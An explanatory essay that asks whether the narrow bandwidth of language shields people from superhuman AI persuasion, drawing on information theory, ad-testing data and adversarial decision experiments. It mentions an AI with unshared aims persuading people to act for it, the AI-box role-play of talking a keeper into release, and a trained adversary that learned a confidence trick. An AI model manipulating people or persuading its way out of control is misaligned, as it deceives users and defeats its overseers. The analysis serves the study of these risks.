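# Does the low bandwidth of natural language protect humans from superhuman persuasion?

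## What is the argument that language is too narrow to manipulate people?

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now persuade people. They learn the patterns of human writing from hundreds of billions of words. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by such models, gives the knowledge they gain from this text as a reason to expect them to be good at persuasion.

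People worry about superhuman persuasion for two reasons. The obvious one is that a machine that changes minds cheaply could distort elections. The other is control over AI itself. If a system ever pursued aims that its makers did not share, it could affect the physical world by persuading people to act on its behalf.

A common argument is that people take in words too slowly for talk to persuade a sane adult to sign away a pension or help with a massacre. If that is right, the low bandwidth of language protects people from even a very capable machine, without anyone having to build a safeguard.

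### What counts as superhuman persuasion, and how researchers measure it

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. This definition depends on the method, whatever the aim. People in the industry sometimes define it differently. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* quotes Dawn Bloxwich, a director at Google DeepMind, who gives persuading people to eat better as an example of manipulation used for good. Under the definition used here, a chatbot that persuades someone to eat better manipulates them if it uses an invented statistic about heart attacks, but not if it uses a true one.

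Superhuman persuasion means persuading clearly better than the best humans at the same task. It does not have to mean being able to persuade anyone of anything, and much of the disagreement about whether it is possible comes from people who assume that it must.

Researchers measure how persuasive a speaker is using the method of drug trials. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, described this method in 2025 on the podcast of the digital-rights group EFF, using hiring software as his example. Researchers recruit hundreds or thousands of people, give the treatment to one group but not another, and compare the average outcomes. In persuasion research, the treatment is a message or a conversation. Nobody tries to persuade the control group, which often chats about something neutral instead.

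Suppose 200 people rate their agreement with "the city should ban cars from its centre" on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average is 48. A chatbot then argues for the ban with 100 of them, picked at random, and talks about cooking with the other 100. Afterwards the first group averages 58 and the cooking group 50. The persuasive effect is 58 − 50 = 8 points. The full 10-point rise from 48 to 58 would overstate it, since the cooking group rose by 2 points without hearing any argument, perhaps because answering the question once had made people think about it.

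An average shift of 8 points among 100 listeners could mean that every listener moved by 8 points, or that 20 moved by 40 points and the other 80 didn't move. A campaign manager would be pleased with either result, but someone worried about an AI that needs only one accomplice should care a great deal which it was. The average also doesn't show whether the change lasts or whether anyone acts on it.

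Effects of this size can already count as superhuman, though they fall far short of mind control. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a June 2026 experiment in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, matched leading AI models against champion debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations about policy. The models moved people's views about 5 points further than the humans did.

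### The argument in four claims

In its strongest form the protective argument has four parts:

1. **Little information passes through language.** People speak and read only so fast, and each word narrows down the possibilities only slightly.
2. **So little cannot steer a mind.** A brain can be in an enormous number of states. A few hundred words cannot pick out and produce the one in which a person does something they abhor.
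3. **People resist persuasion.** They consider who is talking and whether it makes sense, and they can always leave.
4. **The best human persuaders show a low ceiling.** Clever and highly motivated people have worked at persuasion for thousands of years, and none of them could reliably talk strangers into ruin. There is probably not much room above them.

The claims about information depend on each other, because a narrow channel would be no obstacle if a small amount of information were enough to change a decision. Resistance to persuasion would protect people however much information language could carry. The record of human persuaders is evidence that something limits them, but it doesn't show what. A critic who shows that language carries plenty of information has therefore answered only part of the argument.

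### Who holds it

None of the people below defends all four claims. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave the most quotable version in an interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, some time after GPT-4 was released. Wiblin had just granted that any intelligence could manipulate people only so much. Caplan went further and said he was confident that the most incredible intelligence in the universe could not put together ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he said. Wiblin agreed and turned to a different worry, that AI systems might overwhelm people by sheer numbers.

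Caplan is very likely right about the ten words. But he chose about the shortest message and the most strongly resisted act anyone could name, so his example does not show that months of conversation could not persuade a lonely man to give away his savings. Caplan does not seem to believe the broader claim either. Earlier in the same interview, he said that a psychologically normal person can hardly listen to a very biased news source for a long time without picking up its views, and he used the word "brainwashing". He also estimated, from polls of his Twitter followers, that his book *Selfish Reasons to Have More Kids* had persuaded people to have some hundreds of children, possibly more than a thousand. Wiblin, whose wife was pregnant, put the chance that the book had tipped his decision at 10 or 20%. Having a child is a major decision, but Wiblin had already been close to undecided, and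 the book gave him a much longer argument than ten words.

In the EFF interview, Narayanan said that people may already be near the limit of what is possible in writing, and he doubts that a "magic piece of text" could persuade someone of a thing they never wanted to believe. He said that people who expect superintelligence soon tend to picture most tasks as being like chess, where programs reached human level and then far surpassed it. He thinks most tasks either have a limit close to human performance, as writing may, or are held back by a lack of knowledge, as medicine is, so that faster thinking would not help much.

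Skill gaps grow very large in games with fixed rules, clear results and little luck. Persuasion has none of those features, so a perfect persuader may be only modestly better than a good one. But famous persuaders tend to succeed with different people. A preacher who fills a stadium might fail to persuade an accountant who falls for a certain kind of salesman. A speaker who could use either approach, and could tell which one would work on a given listener, would persuade more people than either of them without any new technique.

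Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor have also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The June 2026 experiment doesn't settle whether they are right, because changing one's mind about a policy doesn't directly harm anyone's interests. Tadepalli notes that the models also got people to give more real money to charity, but it is unclear whether a donation goes against the donor's interest.

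*Risks from AI persuasion* gives an evolutionary argument that people resist manipulation. People whom any stranger could exploit would have left fewer descendants, so it should not be easy for an untrusted party to manipulate someone. This argument doesn't cover parties the listener trusts, and plenty of people now take advice from a chatbot daily. *Risks from AI persuasion* also allows that better machine-made text and video could make short persuasive encounters far more effective than anything people are used to. El-Sayed and Brown (2024), who map the ways AI systems persuade, point to theories that argument and persuasion were fundamental to the evolution of language. If those theories are right, people shaped language partly to persuade each other, and evolution may have favored skill at persuasion as well as resistance to it.

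### Chess with half the pieces

A more careful version of the argument, which has circulated on AI-risk forums, is that intelligence is only useful when combined with information to work on and actions to choose from. A mediocre player will beat a chess program that is far better than any human if the program has to play with half its pieces. Similarly, a brilliant machine trying to get someone to kill their own grandmother will probably fail if all it can do is send them 500 words. It would have a much better chance if it also had legs and a gun.

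The analogy shows that a handicap can outweigh a large advantage in skill, but not that being limited to words is a handicap of that size, which is the point in dispute. It may be a smaller handicap, more like giving up one pawn.

A lot of everyday persuasion also depends on what the persuader can offer, which makes it closer to trade. An employer can pay, and a car salesman can offer a drive in a nice car. A mother who asks for flowers on Mother's Day will be sad if they don't come, and her children will have to face her, whereas nobody has to face a chatbot after closing the laptop. A program that has only words starts without most of these advantages, though it can give good advice, and people reward good advisers with trust.

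How convincing all this is depends on how much persuasive power is in question. The same forum discussion sorts it into a ladder.

| Level | What the persuader could do | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Subhuman | Convince people of well-supported ideas, but sell less well than a decent salesman | Hardly any; AI systems passed this level some time ago |
| Ordinary human | Match a friend who badly wants something, or the best salesman at the local dealership | Much human persuasion is trade, and a program has little to trade |
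| Charismatic leader | Give people new goals, so that they devote their lives to a cause | Such leaders may owe more to their circumstances than to their skill |
| Charismatic leader at scale | Do this to very many people at once, with a message fitted to each | Fitting a message to a person may add little to fitting it to a type of person |
| Hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means they cannot follow | Hypnosis seems to need a willing subject, and has limits even then |
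| Arbitrary control | Make a person do anything their body is capable of | Nobody may be able to work out the right input, or to deliver it in words |

The top level is not quite absurd, because for any action a body can perform, some state of the brain presumably leads to it, and scientists have triggered seizures in rats by activating particular neurons. But they did this by putting light-sensitive proteins into the rats' brains and shining light on the exposed tissue, and a chat window gives no such access. A seizure is also a crude breakdown, and picking up an axe and carrying it across the room takes much more organisation. A sceptic can comfortably accept the first four levels and deny the last two.

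### The mind as insecure software

The opposing camp thinks sceptics are wrong to imagine themselves hearing a machine's case and stubbornly refusing, so that the machine has to overcome the refusal by being persuasive in the way a person is. This camp instead sees the brain as a computer-security expert might, as a system of parts with a vast number of possible paths through it, some of which lead to results an attacker wants. Software engineers can at least state the conditions that a secure program must satisfy. No human comes close to meeting the matching conditions for a mind, which might be that it never accepts an invalid argument, never enters a state in which it harms itself, and never passes a bad idea on to another mind.

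On this view, stubbornness may not help, because the attacker can target a belief that the listener isn't guarding. For example, someone who leaves an argument with a machine certain that it could never change their mind may conclude that it is safe to keep chatting with it every evening, and that could be the belief the attack targeted.

This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that simply refusing makes them invulnerable, but it is weaker as a prediction. A system can have flaws that an attacker cannot find, or cannot reach through ordinary conversation. People who break software also have the advantage that they can usually practise on a copy first. Believers sometimes cite the AI-box role-play, in which one person plays an imprisoned AI and tries to talk another into releasing it, but the transcripts of the best-known games remain unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell what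 persuaded anyone.

Some heads of AI companies also expect AI to be very persuasive. On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, which "may lead to some very strange outcomes". In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote in October 2026 that super-persuasive machines would "one-shot" many people, and that he might be among them.

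Altman and Caplan can both be right. For Altman's forecast to come true, a machine must beat the best human persuaders by a clear margin, which could happen around the middle of the ladder. Caplan's remark rules out something near the top.

### Three places where a limit could sit

Talk of language being "narrow" runs together three possible limits on a persuader.

The argument can appeal to three limits. The most literal is how much the speaker can get across in the time available. The second is how much the speaker can find out about this particular listener. People who look and talk alike may differ inside, just as two computers can show the same picture on the screen while one runs Windows and the other Linux. An attack that works on one of those computers will generally fail on the other. The third limit is how far a listener will move, even when a speaker who knows them well says the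 best possible thing.

A speaker can have ample time to talk to people without knowing much about them, and may fail to persuade them even with both time and knowledge. A television advertiser can buy all the airtime in the country and still have little idea who is watching. A woman who has been married for thirty years knows her husband about as well as anyone can and is able to talk to him every evening, but she may still not persuade him to see a doctor.

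The claim that language carries little information is separate from the claim that people resist persuasion. Even if language carries little information, a few words might be enough to steer someone if the speaker knows which ones to use and the listener is already close to acting. The limited success of human persuaders is the hardest evidence to interpret, because a canvasser may fail for several reasons. She may have run out of time, misjudged the householder, or met someone whom nothing would have moved. A machine with endless patience and a long memory could do something about the first two problems, but not the third.

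## How much information does language carry, and how much does a decision need?

The rate at which a speaker can convey information is the easiest limit on persuasion to measure, and scientists have been measuring it in bits since the 1940s. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, such as a coin toss. In a game of Twenty Questions, a well-chosen question halves the number of things the other player could be thinking of. Each answer therefore supplies one bit, and twenty answers are enough to tell apart 2^20 things, or about a million. Picking one item out of N equally likely ones takes log₂ N bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of items that can be told apart.

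In real life, some options are more likely than others. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits when it happens, so predictable events carry very little information. If a shopkeeper says "good morning" to a customer who was 99% sure of hearing it, the greeting carries about 0.014 bits. If the shopkeeper instead says "the shop is on fire", which the customer would have given a one-in-a-million chance, the message carries about 20 bits.

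This way of counting comes from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which treats communication as the problem of reproducing at one place a message that someone chose at another. The capacity of a channel, such as a telephone wire or a conversation, is the largest number of bits per second it can carry reliably. People who call language low-bandwidth mean that this number is small. Shannon deliberately left meaning out of the theory, so two messages that were equally hard to predict contain the same amount of information, even if one reports a cricket score and the other declares war.

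### How much a sentence carries

A letter picked at random from an alphabet of 26 carries 4.7 bits. Letters in English carry far less because they are partly predictable. Anyone who has read "the room was not very l" can make a decent guess at the next letter. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon measured this predictability by having a reader guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, repeating each guess until it was right. In one passage of 102 characters, the reader's first guess was right 79 times.

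Shannon then imagined that the reader had a twin who would always make the same guesses. If someone told the twin only how many guesses each character had taken, the twin could reconstruct the passage. The list of numbers therefore contains as much information as the text, and since most of the numbers are ones, it doesn't contain much. Shannon calculated that each new letter carried between 0.6 and 1.3 bits when the reader knew the previous 100. The usual round figure is one bit per letter. The samples all came from one biography of Thomas Jefferson, and Shannon acknowledged considerable sampling error.

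Language models now do the same guessing on a much larger scale. In *From "um" to "yeah"*, Bergey and DeDeo (2024) used one to predict each word in about 55,000 twelve-word stretches of recorded English conversation from the preceding half minute or so of talk. On average, each word carried about 4 bits of information. More than a tenth of the words carried less than half a bit, and "uh", "um" and "like" alone made up 6% of the speech.

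A ten-word sentence of ordinary printed English carries about 60 bits, at one bit per character and six characters per word, including the space. That is enough to pick out one sentence from 2^60, or about 10^18. Ten words of casual conversation carry about 40 bits, enough to pick out one from about a trillion. So when Caplan says that no ten words could make him kill himself, he is ruling out every one of an enormous number of sentences. If he is right, the reason must be something about him, because there are plenty of different things to say.

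### How fast people speak, read and act

The best-known figure for the information rate of speech is 39 bits per second, which Christophe Coupé and colleagues published in 2019 after comparing 17 languages. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, they worked out how hard the next syllable is to guess in each language, which gave between 5 and 8 bits per syllable, and multiplied that by the number of syllables people speak per second. Dan Dediu, one of the researchers, told Language Magazine that speakers of Japanese and Spanish produce about 50% more syllables per second than speakers of Vietnamese and Thai. But the faster languages carry less information per syllable, so the information rates are nearly the same.

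Bergey and DeDeo's figure for conversation is only 13 bits per second, and they attribute the difference from the 39-bit figure to context. "Protein" is a rare word and carries a lot of information by itself, but it carries much less at the end of a sentence about why people should eat more fish. A listener who is following the conversation can predict more of it than someone who guesses syllable by syllable, so the 39-bit figure overstates how much information a persuader can convey per second.

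Reading is somewhat faster than listening to ordinary speech. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, and fiction at 260. At six bits per word, 238 words per minute is about 24 bits per second. A machine wouldn't gain much by talking faster. According to *A Lingering Question Addressed*, several studies have found that people understand recordings well at up to 275 words per minute, which is less than twice the speed of a comfortable lecture.

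In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) make the broader claim that human perception, thought and action all run at about 10 bits per second. One of their examples is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second. At one bit per character, that is 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and that 1,000 possibilities correspond to about 10 bits.

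Their other examples give similar rates. The record holder for memorising binary digits recalled 1,467 after five minutes of study, or about 5 bits per second. The champion at memorising a shuffled pack of cards took 12.74 seconds, a rate of 18 bits per second. Expert StarCraft players manage about 10. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses collect about a billion bits per second, so the brain discards nearly all of what comes in.

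The figure of about 10 bits per second is rough. The same table lists 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so the rate depends considerably on the task.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises a more basic objection from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he called Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Understanding what someone is saying is mostly a conscious task, so the higher rate for movement doesn't help a persuader much.

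People may also absorb a great deal without noticing. That would matter more here, since a listener might unconsciously pick up things from a voice or a face. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment in which raising kittens among vertical stripes partly rewired the part of the brain that handles vision. If the kittens learned only that edges now fall within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, they learned log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Sceptics about persuasion might cite this calculation, but it works against them, because those 2 bits reorganised part of a brain. A warm tone of voice may also carry few bits, and it can still change how a listener takes everything else.

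It is also unclear how well the 10-bit figure applies to persuasion. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that it counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. In typing, for example, hitting the same key slightly harder adds no bits, because the text comes out the same. Persuasion, unlike typing or memorising cards, has no right answer, so nobody knows exactly which differences to count. Still, none of these objections would raise the rate at which people take in language from tens of bits per second to thousands, so the premise that language has low bandwidth is sound.

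### How many bits a decision takes

A 14-minute spoken conversation at 39 bits per second carries 14 × 60 × 39 = 32,760 bits, or about 4 kilobytes. A typical phone photo is several hundred times larger. The other estimates give even smaller totals for the conversation.

| What is being measured | Bits per second | Total in 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, guessed syllable by syllable (Coupé and colleagues) | 39 | 33,000 bits, or 4.1 kilobytes |
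| Silent reading of non-fiction (Brysbaert's speed, at six bits per word) | 24 | 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes |
| English conversation, guessed in context (Bergey and DeDeo) | 13 | 11,000 bits, or 1.4 kilobytes |
| Human behaviour in general (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 8,400 bits, or 1 kilobyte |

A decision needs little information. Picking one action out of a million takes 20 bits, which speech carries in half a second at the highest rate in the table and two seconds at the lowest. Even at the lowest rate, a 14-minute conversation can specify about 400 such choices.

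A request can name an action clearly and still fail, as "Give me your house" almost always does. The more relevant number is how rare successful messages are. Suppose a car dealer has many possible opening lines, and one in four would sell a particular customer the car. Picking a good one takes 2 bits. If only one in a million would work, it takes about 20 bits, and if one in a billion would, about 30, which still fits comfortably into ten words. If no message would work, extra bandwidth won't help.

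The dealer also has to know which line to use, and can learn some of that from the customer. Someone who does half the talking in a 14-minute conversation conveys about 5,500 bits at Bergey and DeDeo's rate. Most of those bits will be useless to the dealer, but 33 bits are enough to identify one person among everyone alive, so a short chat can easily convey the few facts the dealer needs.

### Why a short message can have a large effect

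Capacity limits how many different outcomes a speaker can choose between. It does not limit how big the chosen outcome is.

A six-digit passcode is one of a million possibilities, so it carries about 20 bits, whether the account it protects holds fifty pounds or fifty million. A fire alarm is either ringing or silent, so at any moment it carries at most one bit, yet it can send two thousand people out of a building in five minutes. It can't specify which staircase they should use or whether they should bring their laptops, because one bit can distinguish between only two outcomes, however large their effects.

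The size of the effect comes from what was already in place, which was the bank's software in one case and the fire drills and people's desire to escape a fire in the other. Conversation works in much the same way. Jiang observes that a few words can call up a large structure of knowledge because the speaker and listener already share a language, a history and a situation, so the speaker only has to add a little. A man who gets the message "Dad's had a fall, come now" may drive two hundred miles through the night, whether or not the message is true, because he already knows who Dad is, where he lives and how to drive, and already cares about him.

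A sceptic can reply that a passcode opens an account only because a bank designed it to, whereas nobody designed people to hand over their savings when they hear the right phrase. The man in the car already loved his father, and no six words would have sent him two hundred miles to rob a stranger. This is a good reply, but it relies on people's resistance to persuasion rather than on the low bandwidth of language.

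The argument that a few hundred words cannot pick out one state of a brain has a similar problem, because a persuader doesn't need to produce one particular state. The arithmetic behind the argument is correct. Zheng and Meister put the storage capacity of the brain's connections at no more than about 5 × 10^14 bits, and dictating that many bits at 39 per second would take around 400,000 years. But if the aim is a signature on a contract, any state in which the person signs will do, and a vast number of such states differ only in irrelevant details, such as what the person remembers about breakfast. The persuader has to supply only enough information to move the person from the states they were likely to be in anyway to one in which they sign, which could be a bit or two for someone who was already wavering.

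### What a narrow channel does prevent

The main thing that is impossible at these speeds is giving someone a detailed new set of beliefs quickly. The King James Bible has about 780,000 words, which take 55 hours to read once at Brysbaert's average speed. Remembering them would take longer, and the reader might still not believe them. A chatbot could perhaps persuade a man in one evening to start going to church, but it could not teach him enough doctrine in that time to defend it against a well-read atheist. The same is true of any worldview that a person must be able to explain and defend to friends the next morning.

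The same limit applies to complicated actions. One sentence may be enough to persuade an untrained person to press a button, but guiding them through the repair of a jet engine would take weeks, even if they were eager to do it. A persuader who wants something complicated done is therefore better off looking for someone who already knows how to do it and only has to decide to.

A narrow channel also makes it hard to control someone closely. A person makes many small choices each day, mostly while nobody is talking to them, and a speaker can't dictate them all. To get a particular result, the speaker must either influence a few large choices or change something that keeps shaping the small ones, such as whom the person trusts.

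All of these limits matter less over longer periods. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits per second around the clock for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. Everything people learn from experience has to fit within roughly that amount, including their first language, their politics and any religion. So people can change deeply despite the low bandwidth, but it takes years. A companion who talks to someone for an hour a day at 160 words per minute says about 3.5 million words in a year, more than four times the length of the King James Bible. Low bandwidth is therefore good protection against a stranger who has ten minutes, but much weaker protection against a companion.

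### Experiments that steered people with very little

We can learn only so much about people from thought experiments about passcodes, because people don't work like locks. Two groups of researchers have directly tested whether a machine can use very narrow inputs to push human brains or choices in a direction picked in advance. Neither group was studying persuasion in the ordinary sense.

In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) scanned the brains of five people as they read 1,000 varied six-word sentences, and recorded activity in the areas that process language. They then fitted a statistical model to predict this activity from the internal representation of each sentence in GPT2-XL, an early language model that is very weak by today's standards. They used the statistical model to predict the activity that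 about 1.8 million sentences would produce, and showed three new people the 250 sentences with the highest predictions and the 250 with the lowest.

As predicted, the first set raised the response in the language areas by 85.7% compared with ordinary sentences, and the second set lowered it by 97.5%. A repeat with four more people and a different scanning schedule produced smaller changes, a 12.9% increase and a 56.6% decrease. Picking one sentence out of 1.8 million takes about 21 bits, so a small message had a large physical effect, even in people whose brain data had not been used to train the model.

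Tuckute and colleagues showed that sentences can raise or lower activity in the brain's language areas, but they did not show that this changes anyone's mind. The sentences that raised activity were mostly odd or ungrammatical, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", and those that lowered it were plain, such as "We were sitting on the couch." They found that the response depended largely on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was. The study also had only seven participants, and the big difference between the two sets of percentages suggests that the exact effect sizes may not be reliable.

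Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, came closer to persuasion, because they changed what people did. They first recorded how people behaved in a simple game and trained a small neural network to imitate them. They then trained a second program, the adversary, against this imitation over many thousands of games until it could influence the imitation's choices. Finally, they used the adversary on real people.

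In their first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and saw a smiley face if the choice had won a reward or a sad face if it hadn't. The adversary decided in advance which squares would have a reward on each turn, and its goal was to make people prefer one of them. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't simply give the target square more. Even so, 157 people chose the target square 70% of the time on average. The adversary achieved this mostly through timing. It put rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one. Each face carries at most one bit, so a game of 100 turns delivers at most 100 bits, about as much as 25 words of conversation.

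Their second game tested attention. People had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes, and it got no feedback on people's responses. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This is a modest effect, though the adversary had very little control over the game.

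In each of the third game's ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could send some of them to a partner, played by the adversary. The experimenter tripled whatever the person sent, and the adversary then returned none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it. Its ten choices came to about 23 bits, roughly the information in six words. An adversary trained to make as much as possible learned a confidence trick without being taught it. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random.

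These games show that a machine can steer people through a channel far narrower than language, but they are weaker evidence of how far people can be moved. The participants had no reason to care which square they clicked, and a smiley face was worth one cent. No one had to act against their morals or give up a belief. The adversary also controlled the payouts, which a machine that could only talk would not. Even so, participants chose the target square only 70% of the time on average.

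In the square-choosing game, two adversaries that could send the same number of bits differed in how well they used them. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one against an imitation of human players and the other against a simple textbook learning algorithm. When both were run on the imitation humans, the first, which had learned how people play, got them to choose the target square 76% of the time, and the second only 58%.

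## Could a very capable system find the words that work?

The adversaries in the square-choosing game had to work out which signals would sway people. Anyone who persuades with words has the same problem on a far larger scale. There are about 10^18 ordinary ten-word sentences, and one of them might get a particular man to sign away his pension, but it only helps a persuader who can tell which one it is.

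We can treat persuasion as a search. The persuader comes up with many candidate messages, estimates how well each would work on the listener, and sends the one that seems best. The result depends on how much the messages really differ in effect and how well the persuader can tell good ones from bad ones.

### How much better is the best of many messages?

Suppose the average message on some topic moves people by 2 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and the effects of different messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. About two thirds of messages then have an effect of between 1 and 3 points. If a persuader drew N messages at random and somehow knew the exact effect of each, the best one would be expected to beat the average by at most

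s × √(2 ln N),

where s is the standard deviation and ln is the natural logarithm. For a thousand messages this is √(2 × 6.9), or 3.7 points. For 10^18 messages it is √(2 × 41.4), or 9.1 points. So a search through every ordinary ten-word sentence would gain less than two and a half times as much as a search through a thousand of them.

To prove the formula, let M be the best message's advantage and t any positive number. The average of e^(tM) is at least e raised to t times the average of M, because the exponential curve bends upwards. That average is also at most the sum of the corresponding averages for all N messages, which for a bell curve is N × e^(t²s²/2). Taking logarithms, the average of M is at most (ln N)/t + ts²/2. Setting t = √(2 ln N)/s minimises this bound and gives the formula.

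The bell-curve calculation is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether persuasive effects follow a bell curve. Suppose instead that one message in a million moves people by 40 points, whereas the bell curve above would produce such a message less than once in 10^300 tries. A persuader who searched ten million messages would almost certainly find one. Yet an experimenter who tested a thousand would have only a 0.1% chance of including one, so the results would probably still look like a bell curve. The calculation therefore shows that a huge search doesn't automatically bring huge power, but it doesn't rule out an exceptional message.

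The calculation also assumes that the persuader draws from a fixed pool of messages. A better writer, or one who knows what worries the listener, draws from a better pool and may gain more from that than from searching longer.

### How much real messages differ

The best evidence comes from American political advertising. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments in which campaigns tested 617 video ads on more than 500,000 people. They used the testing company's complete archive of such experiments, so nobody could have left out the failures.

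*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* used a statistical method that separates real differences between ads from chance differences in who saw them. In the 2018 races, the average ad shifted people's stated vote by 2.3 points, and the true effects had a standard deviation of 1.4 points (corrected from 1.5 in the paper's errata). In the 2020 presidential race, the average was 0.8 points and the standard deviation 0.3. If these effects followed a bell curve, the expected effect of the best of a thousand ads would be at most about 7.5 points in 2018 and 2 points in the presidential race. These effects were measured in a survey right after viewing. The errata give a factor of about 100 for converting them to the smaller effects in a real campaign, where people half-watch the ad and then forget it.

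Other kinds of messages show a similar pattern. Hewitt and colleagues cite a comparison of 22 messages promoting flu vaccination, in which the effects ranged from 1 to 3 points.

They also checked whether anyone could have predicted which ads would work. Research assistants recorded features of each ad, such as whether it was angry or enthusiastic, who spoke in it, and whether it cited facts. Features that worked in 2018 often failed in 2020, and only one of 39 tests found a feature that predicted success consistently across elections. Pushier ads did more for a candidate's popularity in both sets of 2020 races, though not for votes.

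Small differences between ads can still make testing worth paying for. In their simulation, a campaign that spends $5 million on ads wins about 25,000 votes without testing, and about 15,000 more if it tests its ads first and runs the best.

These numbers come from a narrow range of messages. Professionals made all the ads in support of one party, the ads had to be fit to show on television, and none could answer a viewer's questions. The numbers show that competent messages of a familiar type differ little in their effects, which makes it less likely that a small improvement in wording would suddenly make a message far more persuasive. They provide almost no evidence about kinds of message that no campaign has tried, so they don't establish the limits of persuasion through language.

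### How many people it takes to test one message

A persuader also needs to find out what worked, and this return channel may be far narrower than the outgoing one. Suppose about half of people say yes to a request, and a new wording might raise that by one percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, an experimenter needs

2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.01² = 39,200

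people for each wording. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. In round numbers, each message takes 40,000 people. Testing a thousand messages would take 40 million people, and at the $2.50 per person that Hewitt and colleagues give as the going rate for testing ads, it would cost $100 million.

So many people are needed because each person's yes or no mostly reflects what they already thought. An answer can carry one bit, but on average it gives only about 0.0003 bits of evidence on whether the new wording made a one-point difference. The persuader can send the message in a few seconds but then has to wait for responses from as many people as live in a small city.

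Larger effects take far fewer people to detect, because the number needed falls with the square of the difference. A ten-point difference takes about 400 people per message, and a 40-point difference about 25. Anyone who tested a message with a 40-point effect would soon know it. But if only one message in a million is that effective, screening a million of them on 25 people each still takes 25 million people.

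Campaigns usually test each ad on a few hundred people, far fewer than 40,000. That is enough because they only need to pick better than chance on average, not to be sure of finding the best ad. They also ask for ratings from 0 to 10, which give more information than a yes or no. A company whose chatbot talked to 100 million people a day could run 2,500 tests of 40,000 people daily without paying participants.

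None of that solves the problem of persuading a single target. A persuader can't reset a person and try again, the way a chess program can replay the same position a million times. A man who has turned down one pitch for his pension is likely to be on his guard against the next. But the persuader, unlike an advertiser, can hear his reply. If he says "My brother lost everything in a scheme like this," the persuader learns more about how to persuade him than it would from a thousand strangers' yes-or-no answers.

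### Choosing the right facts is hard even on paper

Choosing what to say could be difficult even for a persuader who had a perfect description of the listener's beliefs and didn't need any test subjects. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) considers a speaker who can reveal any selection from a list of facts to a listener who updates strictly by the rules of probability. The problem is to decide whether some selection would raise the listener's belief in a claim above a chosen level, such as 90%.

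Checking a proposed selection of facts is easy, because it takes one calculation of what the listener would believe after hearing it. Finding a selection that works is harder, because each fact can change what the others mean. A jury may think it damning that the accused owned a gun, until it hears that he reported the gun stolen a month before the crime. The speaker therefore can't score each fact separately and reveal the highest scorers. With 50 facts, there are 2^50 possible selections, or about 10^15.

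Wojtowicz proves that this problem is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found a fast method that solves every case of any of them, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though this conjecture, P ≠ NP, remains unproved.

The standard way to prove that a problem is this hard is to rewrite a known NP-complete problem as the new one. Wojtowicz uses exact cover, the problem of deciding whether some of the sets in a collection together contain every item exactly once. This rewriting has a gap because it treats sets with no item common to all of them as if no two overlapped, and in the cases it constructs, the speaker could reveal everything. The theorem is still true, because a related problem, set cover, can replace exact cover.

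Suppose, for example, that a defence lawyer's jury can imagine 30 stories in which her client is guilty. Each fact she could reveal rules out several of them, but also rules out one story in which he is innocent. A 31st guilty story will survive whatever she says, so she needs enough innocent stories left to outweigh it. That means she must rule out the other 30 with only a few facts. Deciding whether, say, eight facts are enough is a set-cover problem.

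If P ≠ NP, no method can be both fast and right for every possible list of facts. But some method might be fast and right for nearly all the lists that come up in practice, or reliably find a selection almost as good as the best. For example, delivery firms plan their routes every morning, although finding the shortest route is hard in the same sense. Wojtowicz also points out that some persuasion problems are easy. When the facts don't affect each other's meaning, the speaker can cherry-pick, as a restaurant does when it prints its ten best reviews out of two hundred.

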